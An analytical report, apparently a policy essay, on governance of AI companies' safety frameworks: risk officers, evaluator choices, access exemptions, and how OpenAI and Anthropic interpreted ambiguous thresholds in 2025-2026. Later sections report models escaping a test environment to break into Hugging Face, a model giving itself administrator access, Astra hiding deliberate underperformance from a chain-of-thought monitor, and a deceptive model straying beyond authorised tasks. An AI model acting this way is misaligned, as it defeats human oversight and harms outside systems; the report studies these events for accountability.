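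The 2025 framework from G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, listed the posts on its governance board, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. Meta's 2025 framework referred to a leadership team that could approve a release, ask for more testing or require stronger safeguards, but it didn't identify the team's members. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gave several internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reached a threshold. An outsider couldn't tell from the text which council would handle a given case. In its August 2025 framework, xAI planned to assign "risk owners" to reduce particular risks. This is useful, but it doesn't settle who decides when a risk owner and the product team disagree.

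Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' published frameworks more systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that work. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

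The median score for having a dedicated risk officer was 0 per cent, which means at least seven of the twelve companies received no credit. The researchers scored documents, so some of those companies may employ such an officer without mentioning it. Even so, an employee or regulator who reads one of their frameworks would not learn whom to hold responsible.

US rules require the largest banks to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Reporting to the committee lets the officer raise objections that the chief executive would prefer to ignore. Anthropic's officer has more direct authority over releases than many risk officers do, but the safety policy does not guarantee the officer a comparable reporting line to the board.

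### Powers on paper and in use

There is some evidence that the power to appoint people is real, since Anthropic's Trust has chosen directors, including Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. There is much less evidence about the power to overrule. No public record shows Anthropic's board or Trust rejecting a Risk Report, or OpenAI's board reversing a leadership decision made under the Preparedness Framework. There is also no documented case of a higher body overturning a finding under a safety framework at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI or G42.

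This silence is hard to interpret. Executives who expect a refusal may drop a plan before anyone refuses it, so the power to refuse could affect decisions without ever being used. The overseers may also agree with the executives, or lack the time and expertise to disagree. Confidentiality makes it hard to tell these explanations apart. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that OpenAI's safety committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had put certain protections in place, but he declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt or change one.

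The best-known case of an AI company's board using its power is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, before the company had a safety framework. The directors said he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back. The dispute was not about a capability threshold, but it showed that a board with clear legal authority over a chief executive may be unable to use it if employees object. At Anthropic, if Mowshowitz has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees could outvote the Trust, so they would not need to threaten to leave.

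## Judgments made by evaluators and access reviewers

Before a chief executive decides whether a model has reached a threshold, other employees choose the tests, run them and summarise the results. These evaluators cannot decide whether the model is released, but they largely determine what executives know about it. Once a model is on sale, access reviewers decide which customers may use it without some of its safeguards.

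### How testing choices change the answer

Evaluators start by deciding what to look for. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that planning determines which harms get attention, what tools an organisation uses and how it measures success. They also say the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so a competent evaluator can often defend several ways of running the same test.

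Evaluators choose how hard to work at drawing out a model's abilities, which they call elicitation. Suppose a model solves a task in 10 per cent of its attempts. If testers give it ten attempts and count the best one, a technique called best-of-N, it will succeed about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), as long as the attempts are independent. If the company had set its warning level at 50 per cent, the model would cross it with ten attempts but not with one.

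The better method depends on the attacker the company has in mind. Someone breaking into a computer knows at once which attempt worked, so 65 per cent is the fairer figure. A novice following laboratory instructions may be unable to tell which of ten answers is right, so 65 per cent is probably too high for that threat.

Staff can also change a score by leaving results out. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and the testing software crashed during 20 of the failures. The score is 30 per cent if staff count the crashes as failures and 37.5 per cent if they discard them. Discarding them is right if the software caused the crashes, but not if the model caused them by misusing its tools. Staff have to read the logs to find out which happened, and they will read fewer logs when they have a deadline.

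The executives then read a summary, whose author has to put the doubts into words. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions, as part of the background to that decision, that some outside testers thought the model "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested". An impression like that may be more informative than a score, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give it. By February 2026 Anthropic was acknowledging that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out confidently that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research.

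### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. Besides the late tests and the missing sixfold margin, it reported that evaluators had changed one test and left standard techniques out of others.

Anthropic's policy had specified some placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. Evaluators replaced them with tasks that they thought were a stronger test of the same benchmark, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It was unclear whether this change required amending the policy. The evaluators made it without an amendment, and Anthropic later accepted that the wording could be read as requiring one.

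Some tests of Anthropic's models lacked basic methods such as best-of-N sampling and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic recorded the gaps in an internal report and judged that they were unlikely to have made its models look much weaker than they were.

| Departure | Did Anthropic call the wording ambiguous? | What Anthropic did about it |
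|---|---|---|
| Tests finished three days late | Yes, on how to define the interval | Clarified the definition and lengthened the interval |
| Different autonomy tasks | Yes, on whether the change required a policy amendment | Clarified the text and said it would try to settle ambiguities sooner |
| Missing elicitation techniques | No | Began tracking the gaps systematically |
| Sixfold margin not established | No | Used rough predictions and noted the problem in the new policy |

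Anthropic resolved both ambiguities itself by rewriting the text after its staff had acted, and it did not say which employees had chosen the original readings. Practice also changed before the rule did among the Veterans Administration doctors in Lipsky's book. But Anthropic disclosed the mismatch and counted it against itself. A less scrupulous company could have adopted the lenient reading and reported nothing.

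The company concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. These aims conflict somewhat, because when a policy leaves more to staff judgment, whoever tracks compliance has less to check. The report describing the elicitation gaps was internal, so outsiders mostly had to rely on the company's claim that all four departures had posed minimal risk.

### Exemptions for trusted customers

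Safeguards against misuse also block legitimate work, because a vaccine researcher or a security tester may ask much the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore relax some safeguards for vetted customers. Each exemption removes part of the protection that executives relied on when they approved the model's release, so the access reviewers' decisions together help determine how much protection there is in practice.

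In 2025, Anthropic offered exemptions for sensitive scientific work to organisations with which it had an established relationship. It checked that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed its usage policy. In 2024, it had also planned to weigh how beneficial the work was, but the 2025 list of checks leaves that out.

Anthropic publishes more detail about cybersecurity, where its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that break into systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The document does not explain who decides when Anthropic and the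 government disagree.

Some of the evidence requirements are specific, but the reviewers keep some discretion because meeting them does not guarantee approval. For example, a small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

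In early October 2026 Anthropic also listed reasons why an organisation might not get access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and it considered whether anyone could compel an applicant to share its access. A later version of the page omits the list, so refused applicants have less information about the possible reasons.

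OpenAI's criteria are broader. *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity and trust checks, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether an independent researcher meets the last criterion.

Anthropic may agree to different usage restrictions with certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the restrictions and safeguards are adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, an annotated copy of the company's terms, notes that there is no mechanism for disclosing which of these exceptions the company has granted.

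### Appeals and numbers

A security firm that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic does not describe a way to appeal to someone who was not involved in the refusal.

One recipient posted Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter from September. The letter limits the customer's exemption from the safeguards to the uses described in the application and reserves the company's right to narrow or revoke it. If the safeguards still block permitted work, the customer can fill in a form, and staff will review that block.

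Users whose accounts Anthropic has banned can appeal to its Safeguards team. That team also designs the systems that detect violations, so its staff are in effect reviewing their own department's work. They may well be the best people to spot a technical error, but they are less likely to conclude that the department's approach is too strict.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, so about 11 per cent of appeals succeeded. In the first half of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, a success rate of roughly 3 per cent (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025).

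The higher rate could mean that reviewers became more generous or that the bans became less accurate as their number grew. Anthropic does not break the totals down by reason, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The totals also include bans for things like opening an account from an unsupported country, so most bans probably have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

Neither company's description of its cybersecurity programme includes the number of applications, refusals or withdrawn exemptions, and neither does Anthropic's 2025 account of its exemptions for scientific work. Outsiders also can't tell how many reviewers there are, how senior they are, or how often two of them would reach the same decision.

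Even a complete count of approved security firms would not show how much discretion the company used in approving them. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe a Dutch study of a computer system that monitored how social workers allocated subsidies. The system recorded the social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. To show its own discretion, the company would also have to publish some of its reasons, with the sensitive details removed.

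### Where Lipsky's theory fits

Lipsky's account of public agencies fits the access reviewers fairly well, because demand has exceeded their capacity. In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer applications for its cybersecurity programme within two business days, but by early October its target was seven. It later set targets of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and warned that high demand was delaying the Red Team reviews.

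Access reviewers also have conflicting goals, since they must get powerful tools to defenders quickly while keeping those tools from attackers. Success at either is hard to measure, because a defender who is wrongly refused may give up, and an attack may never be traced to a mistaken approval.

Access reviewers need routines for checking applicants. Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This is sensible, but it favours people with formal credentials over equally skilled people without them.

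Applicants depend less on these reviewers than welfare claimants do on caseworkers, though, because they can still use the ordinary models and may be able to get an exemption from a rival developer.

Evaluators fit Lipsky's theory less well. They assess a few models, have no queue of clients, and write for executives who will read their work. Like the staff Lipsky describes, they have unclear goals, and rushed work was one reason Anthropic lengthened its testing interval. But the pressure on them comes from release schedules and managers who want a usable answer, so his explanation that staff take shortcuts to cope with a crowd of clients doesn't apply.

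OpenAI has tried to decide in advance what staff should do when they can't resolve an alarm in time. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes procedures under which automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model in training or testing. Staff must now pause the run unless they can establish within a further 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an hour could pass between detection and pause. The staff still decide what counts as a false alarm, and they know that stopping a large run is expensive.

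### From caseworkers to system designers

Many decisions about access never reach a reviewer, because software makes them. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a similar change at Dutch government agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once decided cases one by one, but as the agencies automated the work, discretion passed to the people who designed the systems and turned legislation into software. The remaining frontline staff mostly answered questions and dealt with unusual cases.

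To build the company's biology classifiers, Anthropic's designers first sorted uses of the model into those they would prohibit, those that were clearly permissible, and those that might be permissible but were relevant to its threat models. They then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers on them. When a biologist asks a borderline question, the classifier responds in seconds, but the designers made the important judgment long before, when they sorted the uses.

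The Dutch agencies' software is only partly comparable to a classifier, because it applied explicit rules that a lawyer could, in principle, have checked against the statute. A classifier learns from examples, so even its designers can't be sure where it will draw the line in a new case. Some of the caseworker's old discretion has passed to the designers, and some is no longer exercised by any person.

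When access checks are automated, frontline staff may have no power to correct a mistake. OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In a thread on the company's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that they had passed the identity check but still couldn't get access. A support employee replied that staff could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not allow retries or appeals.

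The researcher suspected a software fault and reported that a colleague on the same team had got through after several tries on different devices. If that is right, the outcome depended on something other than the published criteria. OpenAI later moved the complaint to a private support ticket. One case can't show how often this happens, but in this one a staff member was in contact with the applicant but had no discretion.

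Putting a person back in charge may not solve the problem. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee automated decisions. Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people cannot do this reliably. He also warns that such policies let agencies and vendors blame low-level staff for faulty systems.

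Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful. They argue that AI moves discretion around an organisation without removing it, and cite a system in the Spanish region of Valencia that flags possible irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants there treat an alert as a starting point and can reject it. Both views could be right, since a civil servant examining one contract can investigate an alert far more thoroughly than a reviewer with thousands of flagged accounts.

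### Who holds the work at OpenAI

Research on private organisations fits the evaluators better than Lipsky's work does. In *Governing Inside the Organization* (2014), the sociologists Garry Gray and Susan Silbey used fieldwork at several sites to study how employees interpret safety regulation. They found that employees of the same organisation may see the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending on their expertise, their authority and how continuous their relationship with the regulator is. They expected these views to affect how far employees comply.

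The person enforcing the safety framework at an AI company is usually a colleague of the people who must follow it. An evaluator who works with that person every week may raise an unclear threshold early, as a shared problem, while an engineer who encounters the framework only when it delays a launch may look for an interpretation that would end the delay. Testing this would take similar fieldwork inside an AI company, but the possibility is a good reason to care where evaluators sit and whom they report to.

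In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). At the end of that month it disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them, the *Financial Times* reported. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, according to the summary of the newspaper's report in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

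OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, different people are responsible for different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The previous head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems. OpenAI's statement named Jain, who supervised the assessments, but none of the three research leaders, so outsiders did not know who led the assessments.

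Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. His argument has merit because evaluators who work beside the engineers learn about new capabilities sooner, and product teams can easily ignore warnings from a separate department. But an evaluator inside a product team may find it harder to report a result that delays the team's launch. A reporting line to Jain would help if Jain, rather than the head of the product team, controls the evaluator's pay and promotion.

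OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model has reached a critical level, so The Next Web overstated the power of a named team when it argued that the team had "owned" that decision under the old structure. The reorganisation is more likely to affect the quality of the evidence. For instance, if each danger has a separate leader, somebody still has to notice when a model falls slightly short of two thresholds and the combination is worrying.

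OpenAI announced its concern about Astra roughly a week after the reported break-up, so its staff could evidently still produce an unwelcome finding. They may have done the work under the new arrangement, or the old team may have done most of it before the change. OpenAI had not said who decided to slow the model down.

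## How OpenAI settled disputed readings in 2026

Four of OpenAI's judgments in 2026 became public enough for outsiders to argue about. They concerned a coding model in February, a break-in by models being tested in July, and two versions of Astra in August and September.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: one condition or two

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had set minimum scores on three tests of hacking skill, and no earlier model had passed all of them. In one test, which simulates attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it applied the label because it could not rule this out.

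The label appeared to trigger the framework's requirement for safeguards against misalignment when a model is used internally at large scale. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model, but the checks ran separately from the model's work. The company conceded that the checks did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal deployment.

In a note in the same document, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give readers the impression that every model at High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

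The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the requirement as applying to any model at High. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own commitments and therefore California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

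OpenAI's reading has some support in the text, because the disputed phrase appears next to the requirement. It also makes practical sense, since a model that loses track of a plan after an hour would struggle to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. But the phrase describes a danger, and a drafter who wanted to create an exception would normally have written one. OpenAI also relied on its own intent, which outsiders cannot check, and cited no drafting records. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. A safety framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning would favour the Midas Project.

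Even if OpenAI was right about the text, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also used a more lenient standard of proof than it had for hacking skill. It had applied the stricter label for hacking because it could not rule the capability out, but it went without the safeguards for autonomy because it had no evidence that the model possessed enough of it. Under the hacking standard, OpenAI probably could not have ruled out autonomy with such weak tests, and the safeguards would have applied under either reading. The company therefore needed both its narrow interpretation and its more lenient standard of proof to avoid the duty.

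The evidence on autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular reported that the model often asked for hints or gave up despite instructions not to, and that it solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. A careful evaluator could have concluded that the model's autonomy was limited, but probably no one could have confidently ruled out the relevant level.

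An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. But the spokesperson did not say who had decided what the framework itself meant, or when, and the note did not include this information either. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### The Hugging Face incident: a threshold without a ruling

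In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and a more capable research prototype.

The part of the Critical threshold on unknown flaws requires exploits "of all severity levels". A model can also reach Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

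Several outside experts thought that the models had reached Critical. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called this the plain reading, and Calvin thought the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. But Johnston also conceded, in Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. To reach Critical, the models might have needed to exploit a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

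Johnston's concession weakens only the argument based on unknown flaws. The definition of a novel attack does not mention severity. A defender of the High rating would instead have to argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, that the attack was not novel, or that the models had more than a general goal. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's later technical report left out the prompt its researchers gave the models, so outsiders cannot settle the last point.

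When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical threshold, OpenAI did not answer directly. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and pointed to a review that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it had never intended to release. It also promised to discuss its completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group "under our Preparedness Framework".

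OpenAI's later statements only implied an answer. On 7 August, it repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but gave no rating for the prototype. On 1 September, it called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". The prototype had therefore not been designated Critical by then, but OpenAI did not explain why in either statement. It may have concluded that the prototype did not reach that level, or that a model it had switched off no longer needed a rating.

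The missing explanation made little difference for the prototype, since switching a model off goes further than halting its development, but it mattered more for the company's other models. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a model from the same family as Astra gave itself administrator access in a separate test run. If OpenAI had explained its decision on the prototype, outsiders would have seen how it understood words like "hardened" before it had to apply them to Astra.

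The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that models that had worked by themselves for days clearly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI's own reading now required safeguards against misalignment. The company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any rule that bases safeguards on a prior judgment of capability has this weakness, because a company that underestimates a model will also apply too few safeguards.

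OpenAI had some defence, because it deliberately switched off its deployment safeguards, which would have stopped the test from measuring the models' full hacking ability. A test also may not count as the large-scale internal use that the framework covers. But turning off protections that block hacking does not explain why nobody was watching what the models did.

OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research to conduct an outside review of only the events of 7 to 13 July. Forlini reported that the activity that led to the break-in had begun in May. The reviewers could describe how the models behaved during the key week, but their assignment did not cover whether OpenAI had followed its framework in the months before.

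### Astra: from suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It told the public the next day. It also informed the White House, where an official described the notification as voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* presents the slowdown as something the framework required.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model, but it does not specify whether suspicion is enough to trigger the halt or whether all work on the model has to stop.

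OpenAI acted on the suspicion, which was the more cautious choice. It was less strict about what had to stop, pausing only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Taken literally, "halt" would have covered more. But OpenAI did more than it had promised before resuming the paused work. The promise requires it only to specify safeguards first, and it waited until the new controls were in place.

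| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding on Astra | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused work that lacked stricter security |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Kept many tasks and its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | No new public finding | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Met Critical, with sufficient safeguards | Announced that release was near |
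| 3 September | Unchanged | Released the model |

OpenAI announced that Astra met Critical four days after restarting the large training run, and announced the same day that the safeguards were sufficient. It never publicly said it had a Critical model without adequate protection, so it never had to say whether its partial pause satisfied the promise to halt. There is no sign that the company arranged the dates to avoid that question, and it needed time to collect evidence. But a company that can choose when to formally confirm its suspicion that a model is Critical also controls when its duty to halt begins.

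OpenAI's explanations of why it slowed down also varied. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Forlini reported that the company dated its two-week training pause from the Hugging Face incident but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". During the slowdown, OpenAI also said it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The main public question was therefore when OpenAI would find the safeguards sufficient.

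### The evidence behind the Critical finding

OpenAI's finding rested on automated tests and on trials in which its experts set Astra to work on real software. In the trials, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes, the experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to try again on the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

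The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have relied on Irregular's result to keep Astra at High, since both routes to Critical involve hardened systems, but it gave more weight to its own experts' trials. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Irregular may require more of a "fully hardened" target than OpenAI requires of a "hardened" one. Neither term has a published definition that would allow a comparison.

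### Why OpenAI found the safeguards sufficient

The finding that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess, because some of Astra's protections had improved while another had weakened.

Astra's improvements were in how it behaved. OpenAI built a test from very difficult hacking problems and planted an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding test equipment. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

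OpenAI became less able to monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra had more control over what appeared there. In one experiment, OpenAI told each model to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong on purpose without being caught. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

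The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and did not test whether the model would succeed. OpenAI also had some reassuring evidence. Monitors that could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack when OpenAI told the model to attack in a version of the cheating test, and the company had no evidence that Astra was inclined to hide its abilities.

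OpenAI therefore decided that better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring of the model's reasoning. The decision may well have been right, but the framework does not specify how much of one protection can replace another. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the evidence of better behaviour comes from tests, and a model that can hide its reasoning is harder to test. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show that the model would behave reliably in other settings.

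According to the system card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch. The company named nobody, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman or a delegate accepted the residual risk of the first Critical model. OpenAI also didn't specify who found that Astra had reached Critical, writing only "we determined".

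OpenAI applied its February reading again in this document. It said the framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra because of the model's hacking skill and its "ability to act autonomously". OpenAI was still treating autonomy as a separate condition, and it now accepted that a model met both conditions. This makes it less likely that the company invented the autonomy condition just to get GPT-5.3-Codex released, though it does not show that the framework's text had always contained it.

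### The promise of a new framework

On 18 August, after the suspicion about Astra arose but before the finding, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Axios reported that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now approaching levels its drafters had only imagined. OpenAI wanted the new version to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, and to fit the settings in which future models would work.

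In September, OpenAI judged Astra under the same two-part definition of Critical that it had quoted on 7 August, so it had not relaxed the threshold in the meantime. Rewriting a rule in the middle of a case would ordinarily be suspicious, because a company could relax a threshold that its product was about to cross.

OpenAI, however, changed its practice without waiting for the new text. It began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and described its approach as one that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It also began monitoring all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, which it estimated added roughly a fifth to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI announced these stricter rules in a blog post, and the framework's amendment procedure did not obviously apply to them.

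### GPT-6.1 Astra and a standard outside the thresholds

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

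The framework's capability thresholds don't cover this problem. They describe what a model can do, and a model can deceive its users often without being any better at hacking or biology. The framework might still have applied indirectly. When OpenAI assessed the original Astra, it decided a model with Critical hacking skills needed "a high standard of model alignment" as one of its protections. If GPT-6.1 Astra had similar skills, leadership could have found that the risk was not sufficiently minimised.

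Or OpenAI may have relied on the alignment requirements it had announced in August, independently of the framework. Jain's reported explanation fits both possibilities. The difference affects accountability. Someone challenging a decision made under the framework can at least point to a published sentence, but with an internal standard, outsiders depend on the company to tell them what the standard was and whether it has changed.

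It is also unclear whether Jain made the decision or only announced it. Under the framework, leadership makes the final decision, so her recommendation would not have been enough. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). An outsider would need the pass mark and both models' results on the same tests to know whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed where GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

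### When OpenAI's readings favoured release

OpenAI clearly used an interpretation to relieve itself of a duty only once, in February. It published that interpretation alongside a model that was ready for release, and admitted in the same document that its monitoring would not have been adequate. In August it accepted heavier duties because of a suspicion, and in September it gave up a planned release. So the company does not always interpret its standards in favour of its products.

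The February case could suggest that OpenAI accepts strict labels when it already has the safeguards they call for. By then it had spent months preparing protections against hackers misusing GPT-5.3-Codex, so calling the model High added relatively little burden. It had no comparable protections against misalignment, and it demanded more evidence before accepting a duty in that area. Astra does not fit this pattern, because OpenAI acknowledged that it might be Critical before the safeguards were ready, and delayed training and release as a result.

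There are at least two plausible explanations for the change between February and August. The evidence had become stronger, since Astra could do things that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. OpenAI had also just had an embarrassing incident, and critics were citing its own framework against it. A company that responds to evidence would probably behave as well without public attention, but one that responds to embarrassment might not. These cases don't show which explanation is right, because the stronger evidence and the public attention arrived together.

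A company can also leave a question open, as the prototype's missing rating shows. OpenAI never said how it read "all severity levels", so it did not have to defend a lenient reading. Critics could dispute the definite claim in the note about GPT-5.3-Codex, but on the prototype they had only a promise of further review.

Outsiders also cannot see how OpenAI arrived at its readings. If its staff had understood the autonomy condition from the start, the February note corrected a drafting mistake. If they discovered the condition only after noticing that the safeguards were missing, the note looks more like an excuse. The phrase "recently realized" fits either account. OpenAI did not publish the date on which someone first raised the problem or the advice that person received, which would help to tell the two apart.

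## How Anthropic judged unclear thresholds and revised its text

OpenAI has mostly dealt with unclear wording by ruling on one model at a time and promising better text later. Anthropic makes rulings too, but it also rewrites its policy often. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stated in a footnote that where the policy was "unintentionally ambiguous", the company would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and would aim to clarify the text in its next update. The footnote did not cover what would happen if the two disagreed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still gives the officer the power to interpret the policy, but no longer includes the aim of clarifying the text afterwards.

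### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic had run all of its models under ASL-2, the baseline. ASL-3 added stronger defences against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

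Anthropic had to prove that a model was far enough below this threshold, or act as though the model had crossed it.

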